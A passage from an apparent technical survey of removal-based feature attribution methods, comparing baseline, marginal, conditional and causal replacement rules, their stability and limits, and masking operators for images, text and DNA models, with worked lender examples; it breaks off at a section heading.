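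Conditional scores still have a meaning. They add up to f(x) minus the model's average output, so their total compares the applicant with the population. They divide that total according to how an observer who knows the model and the population would revise their prediction on learning the applicant's features one by one, in random order. On learning that the applicant lifts well, this observer infers that he is a man, and hence that the model will recommend him. Watson writes of marginal, conditional and causal replacement that "each is the right answer to a different question". That seems correct, but someone who reads the 0.05 for lifting as a comparison with weaker applicants is mistaken about which question it answers.

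### The search for a neutral reference

One could argue that a reference containing no information would remove the need to choose, because attributions would then show what each feature contributes, not just relative to a chosen reference. Some fields seem to offer such a reference. Higgs and colleagues call zero a natural choice in image classification, where near-zero pixels are often uninformative background, and Merrick and Taly mention the empty string for a text sentiment model.

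Zero is also the usual choice elsewhere. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses it because people typically consider it neutral. But for a yes-or-no feature, zero means "no". If a health model predicts lower risk for people who don't smoke, comparing a non-smoker with an all-zero reference attributes none of that reduction to not smoking, because smoking is also zero in the reference.

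*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) describes a similar problem with microscope slides of tissue. The model receives each patch of a slide as a vector of learned features, and a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning. The average over the dataset tends to favour the more common class. The paper compares tumour slides with patches from slides without tumours instead of looking for a neutral input.

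For tabular data, AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* suggests that a reference with "very low information content" is often desirable, such as an applicant with the average or median value for each numeric feature and the most common value for each categorical one. This is a sensible reference, but the attributions then explain why a college accepted this applicant rather than an average one, so an applicant with average grades will get zero attribution for grades. That may be exactly what the user wants.

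*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a better neutral reference, based on how people use the model. If a decision depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold, a neutral reference is an input that scores exactly at the threshold. The attributions then add up to the difference between x's score and the threshold.

However, many inputs score exactly at the threshold, and using different ones as the reference can change the attributions. Suppose the threshold for a × b is 6. The references (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1) all score 6, so all are neutral in this sense. For x = (4, 3), the first reference attributes 6 to a and 0 to b, the second 2.5 and 3.5, and the third −4 and 10.

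Izzo and colleagues therefore add a rule for models whose score only rises or only falls with each feature. They set every feature that raises the score to the same percentile p of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers it to the opposite percentile. As p goes from its lowest to its highest value, the score rises continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it must cross the threshold at some point, and they use the input at that point as the reference.

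The rule is reasonable, but it makes the reference depend on the population, so the attributions can change even when the model, input and threshold stay the same. If a and b are positive and have the same distribution, the rule selects roughly (2.45, 2.45) and attributes 4.2 to a and 1.8 to b. If b is twice as large as a at every percentile, it selects (1.73, 3.46), and the attributions become 7.3 and −1.3.

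Izzo and colleagues tested their neutral reference with neural networks on synthetic data and credit card defaults. As they removed features, only the neutral reference made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both datasets. Confidence reached zero largely because this reference has a predicted probability of 0.5, where their measure of confidence is zero. They also retrained the networks without the top-ranked features to see which reference's ranking led to the largest drop in accuracy. References drawn from the data did best on the synthetic problem, and the neutral reference did best on the credit card data. The computation needed to find the neutral reference grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and they leave models that don't make yes-or-no decisions to future work.

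A reference at the threshold is a good choice for explaining why a score is above or below the threshold, but the wrong choice for explaining how an applicant differs from a typical one. So the proposal is best understood as a proposal to ask a well-motivated question, and the user still has to decide whether it is the right one.

### Finding the implied question in the software

To learn what comparison an existing set of scores reflects, a reader can check the setting that holds the reference and, if it is empty, the tool's default. In Captum, a library for PyTorch models, *Integrated Gradients* takes its reference from the `baselines` setting and uses zero for every input if that setting is omitted. What zero represents depends on the preprocessing code. AWS's tool, which no longer accepts new customers, uses a clustering algorithm to compute a reference from the dataset if the user doesn't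 supply one.

SHAP's `KernelExplainer` requires a background dataset, `data`, and replaces missing features with values from it. For larger problems, its documentation suggests summarising the data by clustering or using a single reference value. Either option saves time but changes the reference distribution.

With tree models, omitting background data can change the removal method. If the user passes background data to SHAP's `TreeExplainer`, the default since version 0.47 is "interventional", its name for marginal replacement. Without background data, it switches to "tree_path_dependent". At each split on a removed feature, this mode averages over the branches, weighting each by the number of training examples that went down it. Those weights can depend on which features are kept, so there may be no fixed set of references to recover. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Shapley library,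 uses a path-dependent mode by default. Its documentation illustrates the interventional mode with the first 100 rows of a dataset, which are a fair sample only if the rows are in random order.

The units of the scores also need checking. By default, `TreeExplainer` explains the log odds of a yes-or-no classifier built with the tree library XGBoost, so a score of 0.1 means a contribution of 0.1 to the log odds, not ten percentage points of probability.

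If a method's attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the references' average score, subtracting their sum from f(x) gives that average. In the example where a got 0 and b got 8, the input scored 12, so the references must have averaged 4. That rules out (0, 0), which scores 0, but not the single reference (4, 1), which scores 4 and also gives attributions of 0 and 8. With (4, 1), a gets 0 because it has the same value in the input and the reference, whereas with (2, 1) and (6, 1) it gets 0 because two effects cancel. If a tool treats the model as a black box, a user can find the references by passing it a function that records every input before scoring it. The references are the recorded inputs with all of x's features removed.

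## Choosing a replacement rule for tabular data

The columns of a table are usually related. Older applicants tend to have longer careers, and people with large mortgages tend to have large incomes. When a removal operator replaces an applicant's income, the new value may not fit the rest of her record. Most of the disagreement about replacement rules is over whether replacement values should fit the rest of the record.

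### Four rules

The rules differ in the value function that goes into the Shapley formula. In these formulas, X is a randomly chosen row from the population:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Baseline:}\quad & v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{D \setminus S})\\
\text{Marginal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{D \setminus S})\bigr]\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]\\
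\text{Causal:}\quad & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

As before, baseline replacement takes the missing values from one reference, marginal replacement takes them from any row, and conditional replacement takes them only from rows that match the kept values. Causal replacement, as defined in *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), sets the kept features by intervention (written "do") and lets the other features respond. Conditioning and intervening can give very different results. For example, conditioning on a street being full of umbrellas selects streets that are usually wet, but intervening by handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain.

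| Rule | Needed besides the model | Model runs for exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One reference | 2^d |
| Marginal | A sample of m rows | About m × 2^d |
| Conditional | A conditional distribution for each of the 2^d sets | About m × 2^d, with m draws per set |
| Causal | A causal graph and the distributions that follow from it | About m × 2^d, with m draws per set |

Sampling feature orders reduces the number of runs for all four rules, but conditional replacement still needs a distribution for every sampled set of features. Looking up matching rows rarely works. With 15 yes-or-no features kept, there are 32,768 possible combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 rows has no match for most of them. The analyst has to fit a separate model of how the features are related, and errors in that model affect the scores.

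The path-dependent mode of TreeSHAP avoids this extra modelling by using the training counts stored in the trees. But trees hold no information about features they never split on, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out. This mode therefore gives those features zero attribution, which makes it a poor substitute for conditional replacement if the aim is to find proxies.

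Sometimes the choice makes no difference. If the features are independent, the kept values carry no information about the missing ones, so conditional and marginal replacement give the same scores. Causal and marginal replacement agree if no feature affects another, a case Chen and colleagues call a flat causal graph. For a linear model, marginal replacement gives the same scores as a single reference at the mean, because the model's average output over the rows equals its output for the average row. That reference may be half male and half female, which is harmless in a linear model but may not be a meaningful input for a more complicated one.

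### Two linked features

Suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants who own a home and 0 to everyone else. The lender also records whether an applicant lives in the north of the city, but the model does not use this. Half of the applicants own a home, half live in the north, and for 90% of applicants either both are true or both are false. We want to explain the score of a homeowner in the north, so x = (1, 1).

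| Rule | v, nothing kept | v, only home kept | v, only district kept | v, both kept | Score of home | Score of district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Causal, if home affects district | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if district affects home | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

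The conditional scores depend on the share of northerners who own a home, which is 0.9. District adds 0.4 if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.2. Home adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, an average of 0.3.

The baseline scores account for the difference between this applicant's score of 1 and the 0 that a southerner without a home would get. The marginal scores account for the 0.5 by which she exceeds the average score of 0.5, and give credit only to the entries that the model uses. The conditional scores divide the same difference according to how learning each fact about her would change a prediction of her score. The causal scores divide it according to how the average score would change if people were given her home or her district, including the effects of whatever else that changed about them.

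The scores in the two causal rows differ, although the data are identical, because each row is based on a different causal direction. Buying a home may lead people to move north, where the houses are, or living in the north may make people more likely to buy. If wealth caused both, the causal scores would match the marginal ones. Data on these two features can't distinguish the three possibilities, so the user has to learn the causal structure from another source. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) leaves causal replacement aside for this reason.

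Frye and colleagues propose a related method that keeps the conditional value function but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the district affects home ownership, the district gets 0.4 and home ownership gets 0.1. If the effect runs the other way, home ownership gets the full 0.5. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. But if the question is about causes, it seems right that the answer depends on which feature affects the other.

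### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the model or true to the data?*, a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and others, gave the two sides of the dispute their usual names. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it gives the district zero attribution when the model ignores the district. Janzing and colleagues defend it on causal grounds, arguing that to find out what an input does in a computation, we should change that input and leave the others alone, however they are related in the population. Chen and colleagues stress that this is an intervention on the model's inputs, not on the things those inputs describe. For example, a clerk can enter "no home" and "north" into the lender's software even if no applicant fits that description.

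The main objection is that the software may then score people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. Replacing only the third almost always breaks this relationship and produces an out-of-distribution input.

In an extreme version of the lender example, every northerner owns a home and no southerner does. A model that uses only home ownership then gives each real applicant the same score as a model that uses only the district. Marginal replacement attributes 0.5 to whichever feature the model uses and 0 to the other. Conditional replacement attributes 0.25 to each feature for both models.

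A defender of marginal replacement would count this as a success, because the models are different and would disagree as soon as a northerner without a home applied. A critic would reply that the scores depend on how the model treats applicants who don't exist, and that someone could exploit this. Slack and colleagues did so in 2020 by building models that, according to Kumar and colleagues, discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the hybrids KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) reports that Frye and colleagues later showed that conditional replacement can uncover such hidden features.

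One of the two main arguments for conditional replacement is that it uses realistic inputs, which Frye and colleagues and Aas and colleagues each developed ways to generate. The other is that conditional scores can reveal when a feature stands in for a protected trait, as neighbourhood did for race when lenders practised redlining. Here, the district's conditional score of 0.2 would alert an auditor to that possibility.

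Critics object to this same 0.2. An applicant who reads it as advice and moves north without buying a home will gain nothing. Merrick and Taly call such credit paradoxical. Janzing and colleagues, in Lu's summary, use a simple linear model to show that conditional scores can fail to distinguish correlated features even when the model responds to them differently. The example shows why, since the operator fills in "owns a home" nine times out of ten when home is missing but the district is kept, and so hardly removes anything. Lu finds a similar problem in text, where a substitute that fits the sentence may influence the output as much as the original word.

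Kumar and colleagues add that conditional scores depend on which columns are in the table. Suppose the lender stores the district in three identical columns. The conditional score of home falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the three district columns get 0.1 each, so district, which the model ignores, now has more total credit (0.3) than home, the only fact it uses. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, and the marginal scores are still 0.5 for home and 0 for the rest. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores if one left out a redundant column.

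Treating the three columns as a single feature restores the original scores. This works well for exact copies, but real columns overlap to varying degrees, and someone has to decide which ones to merge. Estimation errors also change the conditional scores. If the analyst's model of the data estimates that home and district match 80% of the time instead of 90%, the scores become 0.35 and 0.15.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Their objections are strong against presenting a score as *the* importance of a feature, but weaker against narrower claims, such as that the lender's model ignores the district, or that the district reveals a lot about who gets approved. Both of these claims are true here, and each rule supports one of them.

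Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, consider an outsider who has no access to the model, only a set of inputs and the model's predictions for them. In the extreme version of the lender example, this outsider could never tell which feature the model checks. Fonseca and Stoyanovich argue that "true to the data" is then the only coherent aim. They trained a network on synthetic datasets with known Shapley values to estimate the attributions that are most plausible given the data and predictions. It performs competitively with methods that need 2 to 10 real SHAP explanations as examples. But the result is an average over models that could have produced the predictions, which differs from conditional replacement. A regulator could use it to decide where to look, but not to establish what a particular lender's model does.

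### How stable the scores are

Two nearly identical applicants should usually get similar explanations. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how much the scores can differ between an input x and a nearby input z:

$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f,z) \rVert_2 \;\le\; g \cdot h \cdot \lVert x - z \rVert_2$$

The double bars denote straight-line distance. The factor h depends on how the method summarises the value function, and is 2√d for Shapley values with d features. The factor g depends on the removal rule. It is L for baseline and marginal replacement, and L + 2BM for conditional replacement.

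L is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes. B is the largest absolute value that the output can take, which is 1 for a probability. M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change as the kept features change. More exactly, if two inputs differ by some distance on the kept features, the total variation distance between the two distributions of the missing features is at most M times that distance. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

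If the features are independent, M is 0 and all three rules have the same bound. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, a formula from Lin and colleagues gives an M of about 1.5. If L and B are both 1, g is 1 for baseline and marginal replacement but about 4 for conditional replacement. At a correlation of 0.99, g for conditional replacement is about 11. Conditional replacement can be less stable because a small change in one feature can lead to very different guesses about another.

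The comparison reverses if the model changes instead of the input. The limit is then h times the largest difference between the two models' outputs, taken over all inputs for baseline and marginal replacement but only over realistic inputs for conditional replacement. When the two features always match, the home-only and district-only models agree on every realistic input, so their conditional scores must be equal, while their marginal scores differ. This also explains why conditional replacement resists the kind of manipulation that Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

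These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues say they are often too conservative, so a higher limit doesn't mean the scores will vary more. The theorems also assume exact value functions, which favors conditional replacement. Experiments on synthetic data confirmed its advantage when the model changes. On a wine-quality dataset, training the network with a stronger penalty on large weights made the scores more stable under all three rules, so a user with unstable explanations may gain more from retraining the model this way than from switching rules.

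### What an attribution cannot guarantee

People often read a positive attribution for income as a sign that a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference has no general guarantee. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- The method is complete: its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score of the references.
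- The method is linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, as are Shapley values with baseline or marginal replacement. Conditional replacement is complete but generally not linear when features are linked. The lender's model depends only on home ownership, so linearity requires the district's attribution to be zero, but conditional replacement gives it 0.2. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover conditional replacement.

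Suppose a model uses only income, and it gives a score of 10 to an applicant who earns 40,000 and a score of 4 to the reference, who earns 20,000. Every complete method attributes the difference of 6 to income, whether the score rises, falls or stays level just above 40,000. Linearity extends this to models with many features.

The general result concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates when one description or the other is true, each measured for the worst-case model that fits that description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two rates can't add up to more than 1, a total the user could reach by tossing a coin. The proof requires that some references lie outside the neighbourhood of x, and that the class of possible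 models is flexible enough for behaviour away from x to vary freely. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition.

The theorem shows that any way of reading the attributions fails for some model in the class. This doesn't prove that SHAP is no better than guessing, because a particular trained model may not be one of those for which the reading fails, and the theorem doesn't apply to classes as simple as linear models. It also doesn't contradict the attribution itself, in which income accounts for the 6 points between the applicant and the reference.

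Bilodeau and colleagues do have evidence that the problem is common. They analyse a simple family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time if the references average zero and their n-th powers average between ½ and 1. (The paper omits the condition that the references average zero, but without it the disagreement can be much rarer.)

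They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Local methods such as the gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. They recommend changing the feature and running the model again to measure the effect directly.

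### What a zero score means

Raskutti and colleagues argue that "irrelevant" needs a definition before a feature can be called irrelevant. This matters when someone cites a score of zero as proof, for example, that a lender's model does not use a protected trait. "Irrelevant" can mean that changing the feature never changes the model's output, that the feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, that the best achievable predictions are just as good without it, or that intervening on it has no effect. They call these different kinds of "null importance", and a feature can meet one definition without meeting another.

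With baseline or marginal replacement, a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores it, since effects can cancel. With conditional replacement, neither a zero nor a non-zero score proves whether the model uses the feature. The district's score of 0.2 shows that a feature can have a non-zero score without affecting the output. For the opposite case, suppose the lender switches to a model whose output is 3 × home − 2 × district. The district's conditional score is now zero for everyone whose two answers match, which is 90% of applicants, even though living in the north lowers each northerner's output by 2 points. The score is zero because the district's correlation with home ownership cancels its direct effect. With marginal replacement, the district's score for a northern homeowner is −1.

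Raskutti and colleagues point out that Shapley values can also mislead someone deciding whether to drop a feature. Suppose one feature affects another, which affects a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The first adds nothing once the third is known, but its Shapley value based on predictive accuracy is still positive, because it improves predictions in the orders where it comes before the others. Comparing the best achievable predictions with and without a feature is a better way to find out whether it can be dropped.

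They also sort definitions of fairness the same way. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected trait, while individual fairness concerns whether the model's output changes with it. If the district were the protected trait, the original lender's model would pass a test of whether it uses the district but fail demographic parity badly, since it approves 90% of applicants in the north and 10% in the south. The marginal score of 0 is consistent with the first result and the conditional score of 0.2 suggests the second, but the approval rates are much better evidence than either score.

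### What happens when people use the scores

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of rule affects people's decisions. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on risks such as fraud and default. For each case, they saw the model's score and either a chart of Shapley values from one of eight formulations or, less often, no explanation. The interface stayed the same throughout. Participants decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

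The table gives odds ratios for five of the formulations. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 means as clear as the average explanation.

| Replacement rule | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean reference | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
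| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

None of the eight formulations reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, with conditional replacement raising confidence the most. The paper warns that this could lead people to rely too heavily on the model. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The standard error for marginal replacement implies a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.1, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

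The test of conditional replacement also relied on less accurate estimates. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the study used networks trained to predict the Shapley values. In benchmarks, these networks identified the correct top feature about 80% of the time for marginal replacement but only 63% for conditional replacement. Some of the charts that raised people's confidence may therefore have misstated the conditional Shapley values they were meant to show. The study left out causal replacement because that method needs assumptions or models that rarely suit fast production systems.

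Automatic measures did not predict which explanations people found clear. The zero reference did best on a test that deletes features in order of their scores, but participants rated its explanations the least clear. Conditional replacement ranked worse on average than marginal replacement on sensitivity to small input changes, which is consistent with the bound from Lin and colleagues. The mean reference ranked even worse, though, and the rankings varied a lot between datasets and models.

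Some measures of faithfulness can't be used to choose a reference. *OperatorSHAP* uses a zero reference for its ten physics problems on regular grids and a mean reference for its two on irregular meshes. It notes that zeros can create physically implausible inputs that spoil the model's predictions. It measures faithfulness by taking 10,000 random sets of features and checking how well the sum of their attributions predicts the change in the model's output, but it computes that change with the same reference as the attributions. For the original lender's model, a zero reference gives home a score of 1 and a mean reference gives it 0.5, yet both sets of scores pass this test perfectly.

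### Choosing by purpose

Baseline replacement is the best rule for a question about a specific alternative, such as a particular approved applicant or the lender's cut-off, with that alternative as the reference. It requires the least computation and is the easiest rule to explain. A zero reference is suitable only if an applicant with a value of zero for every feature is worth comparing with.

Marginal replacement is the better default for debugging or for checking which inputs a model uses. Users can check a sample of the hybrid rows it creates and, if many are impossible, choose references closer to x. A zero score alone doesn't show that a model ignores a feature, and varying the feature directly across many rows is a much stronger test.

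Conditional replacement suits an auditor looking for proxies, or a scientist who cares more about the data than about one model. It is worth using only if the analyst can model the relationships between features well, and the analyst should merge near-duplicate columns first. Computing marginal scores as well helps with interpretation, because a feature with a large conditional score and a marginal score near zero probably gets its conditional score from its correlation with other features the model uses. If the two sets of scores barely differ on a sample of cases, the simpler marginal rule is enough.

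To estimate what would happen if a person changed something in their life, an analyst needs causal replacement and a causal graph they are willing to defend. Even then, the scores divide up an existing difference, and Bilodeau and colleagues' results are a reason not to read them as instructions for what to change. An applicant considering a specific change should ask the lender to score her application with that change and any others it would cause.

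## Removing parts of images and text

Researchers can remove an applicant's income from a model's input by replacing it with someone else's. A patch of a photograph or a word in a sentence has no such obvious substitute, so they use black squares, blur, placeholder tokens and generated content. The model's output then depends on the replacement as well as on what was removed.

### What each operator leaves behind

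Painting a patch black, or in the image's average colour, removes everything inside it but adds a uniform shape with sharp edges. Random noise adds a texture instead. Blur avoids hard edges but, as Wang, Qin and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), it removes only fine detail and keeps coarse shapes and colours. An inpainting model generates new content from the surrounding pixels. This leaves no visible gap, but what appears there depends on the generator.

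For text, the simplest operator deletes the word, which shortens the text and often breaks its grammar. Other operators keep the word's position but replace the word with a special mask or padding token, replace its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with zeros, or set the attention mask so that the rest of the network ignores the position. Others replace the word with a random one that makes no sense there, or use a language model to generate one that fits.

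A removal method can affect the scores in three ways. The replacement may be evidence for some output, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and a generated infill may restore the evidence the method was supposed to remove.

### When the replacement is evidence

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches changes its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An attribution method that relies on such outputs would count the irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour, because covering them lowered the tumour score.

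They call this effect missingness bias. To measure it, they black out patches at random and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here p_c is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of altered ones. The bias is zero if the shares match. If the model labels half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is about 0.37.

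Some of this shift may be legitimate, since a scan with its tumour covered should look healthier. But Sridhar and colleagues find that the skew persists when they leave the central patches uncovered, where tumours are most likely to be. The measure compares only totals, so it misses errors that cancel out across images.

Filling the removed pixels with another colour doesn't necessarily help. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers medical images in which a "missing" value can itself mean something to a doctor. Using the image's mean, or the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, has the same problem.

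The effect can be large in genomic models. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) study models that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 512 DNA letters. The table gives the models' average output for real binding sites, for inputs with every letter replaced by N (the code for an unknown letter), and for random letters.

| Protein | Real binding sites | All N | Random letters |
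|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| GATA1 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| TBP | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| SP1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| CTCF | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

For MAX, attributions that sum to the difference in score between the input and its fully removed version total 0.84 if the letters are replaced with N, but only 0.01 if they are replaced with random letters. For TBP, random letters score higher than real binding sites. For CTCF, a string of N's scores above the decision threshold even though it contains no evidence.

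Replacing the letters that matter most for CTCF can therefore raise the score. On a subsample of sequences, the average output rose from 0.676 to 0.767 after Han and Kim replaced the 128 highest-ranked letters with N. They recommend running the model once on a fully masked input before drawing conclusions from masking.

### Black pixels and Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline image. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets an attribution of zero, no matter how much the model depends on it.

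Suppose a model detects dark spots by subtracting the brightness of a central pixel, p, from that of its surroundings, q, so that f(p, q) = q − p. Black is 0 and white is 1. An image of a black spot on white, (0, 1), scores 1. Integrated Gradients gives these results for four baselines:

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution to centre | Attribution to surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
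| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred image (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first row is correct as a comparison with a black image, which also has a black centre. But someone who reads the map as showing what the model used will conclude that the spot itself didn't matter.

Changing the colour of the baseline only changes which pixels get zero attribution. A grey baseline gives zero to grey pixels, and an average of many photographs gives zero to any pixel that matches the average. A blurred copy of the image differs from the original mainly at edges and in fine texture, so a pixel deep inside a large, even area gets zero whatever its colour.

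Averaging the attributions from several baselines works better. With black and white baselines, the centre and the surroundings each get an average attribution of 0.5. No colour automatically gets zero, because a pixel can't match both baselines. A varied set of real images has the same advantage, provided the user averages the attributions and not the images. Contributions of opposite sign can still cancel, as in the bicycle model described earlier.

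### Unfamiliar inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the replacement function defines the counterfactual, because it supplies the text that the original is compared with.

Hooker and colleagues argued earlier that strange altered text makes it unclear whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input looked odd. Hase and colleagues find this explanation insufficient. They say the cause is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced a word and the output changed. If the model had been familiar with the altered text, it would be a different model.

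People expect the score to show how the model has learned to use the words as evidence. Hase and colleagues object that training data don't determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it was trained on, so the response depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the sentiment of single words, then explains it by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score is then a comparison with the output for a token that never appeared in the sentiment data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

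They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film-review sentiment and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five operators, and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask token, and the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 5.5 percentage points. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Averaging over infills from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

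Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered inputs are, which seems to make infilled inputs look less familiar than they are. If a language model has to rewrite most of a film review, it may produce a fluent review with the opposite opinion. This misleading text then lowers the classifier's accuracy even though it isn't unfamiliar.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured familiarity more directly, in a model that predicts the next token. They calculated how improbable 200 original film-review sentences were under the model and set a threshold that 99% of them fell below. They then replaced the words that various attribution methods ranked highest and counted how many altered sentences exceeded the threshold. The table gives the range over three attribution methods for two versions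 of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma, one fine-tuned for this task and the other a general instruction-following model. "Editors" are language models trained to fill the gaps.

| Operator | Flagged, fine-tuned model | Flagged, instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
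| Editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

For the instruction model, only the editors produced text that usually looked normal. The near-zero rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text, which would be good for explanations. But they also note that fine-tuning erodes general knowledge of language, so this model may just be worse at detecting odd sentences.

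### The mask token as a neutral blank

The mask token worked well for BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words. GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token and are not normally trained with mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that replacing a word with a mask token cancels its meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts. Wang and colleagues make the same claim in the same words for GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. Neither appendix supports the claim with a measurement, and the 93–99% in the table above is evidence against it, at least for the instruction-following Gemma.

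Qin and colleagues also list which token serves as the "mask" for each of their 50 models. For Llama 2 it is the unknown-word token, for Llama 3 a reserved token, and for many Qwen models a token for padding or the end of a text. For one Llama variant it is the marker that ends a speaker's turn. A model may well treat the end of a text or a turn as meaningful.

The choice of mask token matters when they compare models. They find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are more sensitive than ordinary models to trivial changes in a prompt. But some of the Llama models in that comparison have different mask tokens, and the comparison doesn't control for this. The finding may still be right, since it also holds between OLMo models that share a mask token.

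Both papers prove that their scores reproduce the model's output on every masked version of an input. The proof works for any masking token, so it can't show that a particular token is neutral.

### When one letter changes the token count

A model receives text as tokens, and changing a few letters can change how a tokenizer divides up the rest. DNABERT-2, one of the genomic models that Han and Kim tested, merges common runs of DNA letters into single tokens. Replacing a letter in the middle of a run with N breaks the run apart. For random sequences of 512 letters, they found these averages:

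| Letters replaced with N | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in DNABERT-2 | 111.5 | 142.3 | 186.2 | 253.1 | 445.9 |

An operator meant to remove 20 letters therefore makes the input 28% longer, and one that removes 300 letters makes it four times as long. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter, so its input stays at 513 tokens in both cases. A change in HyenaDNA's output reflects the replaced letters, while a change in DNABERT-2's output also reflects the new division into tokens.

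Han and Kim credit Kurth and colleagues with a fair way to compare a model that merges letters into tokens with one that does not. The method replaces whole tokens in the first model and the same total number of letters in the second. The same problem can arise in ordinary text if an operator replaces characters or parts of words.

### Making the model used to gaps

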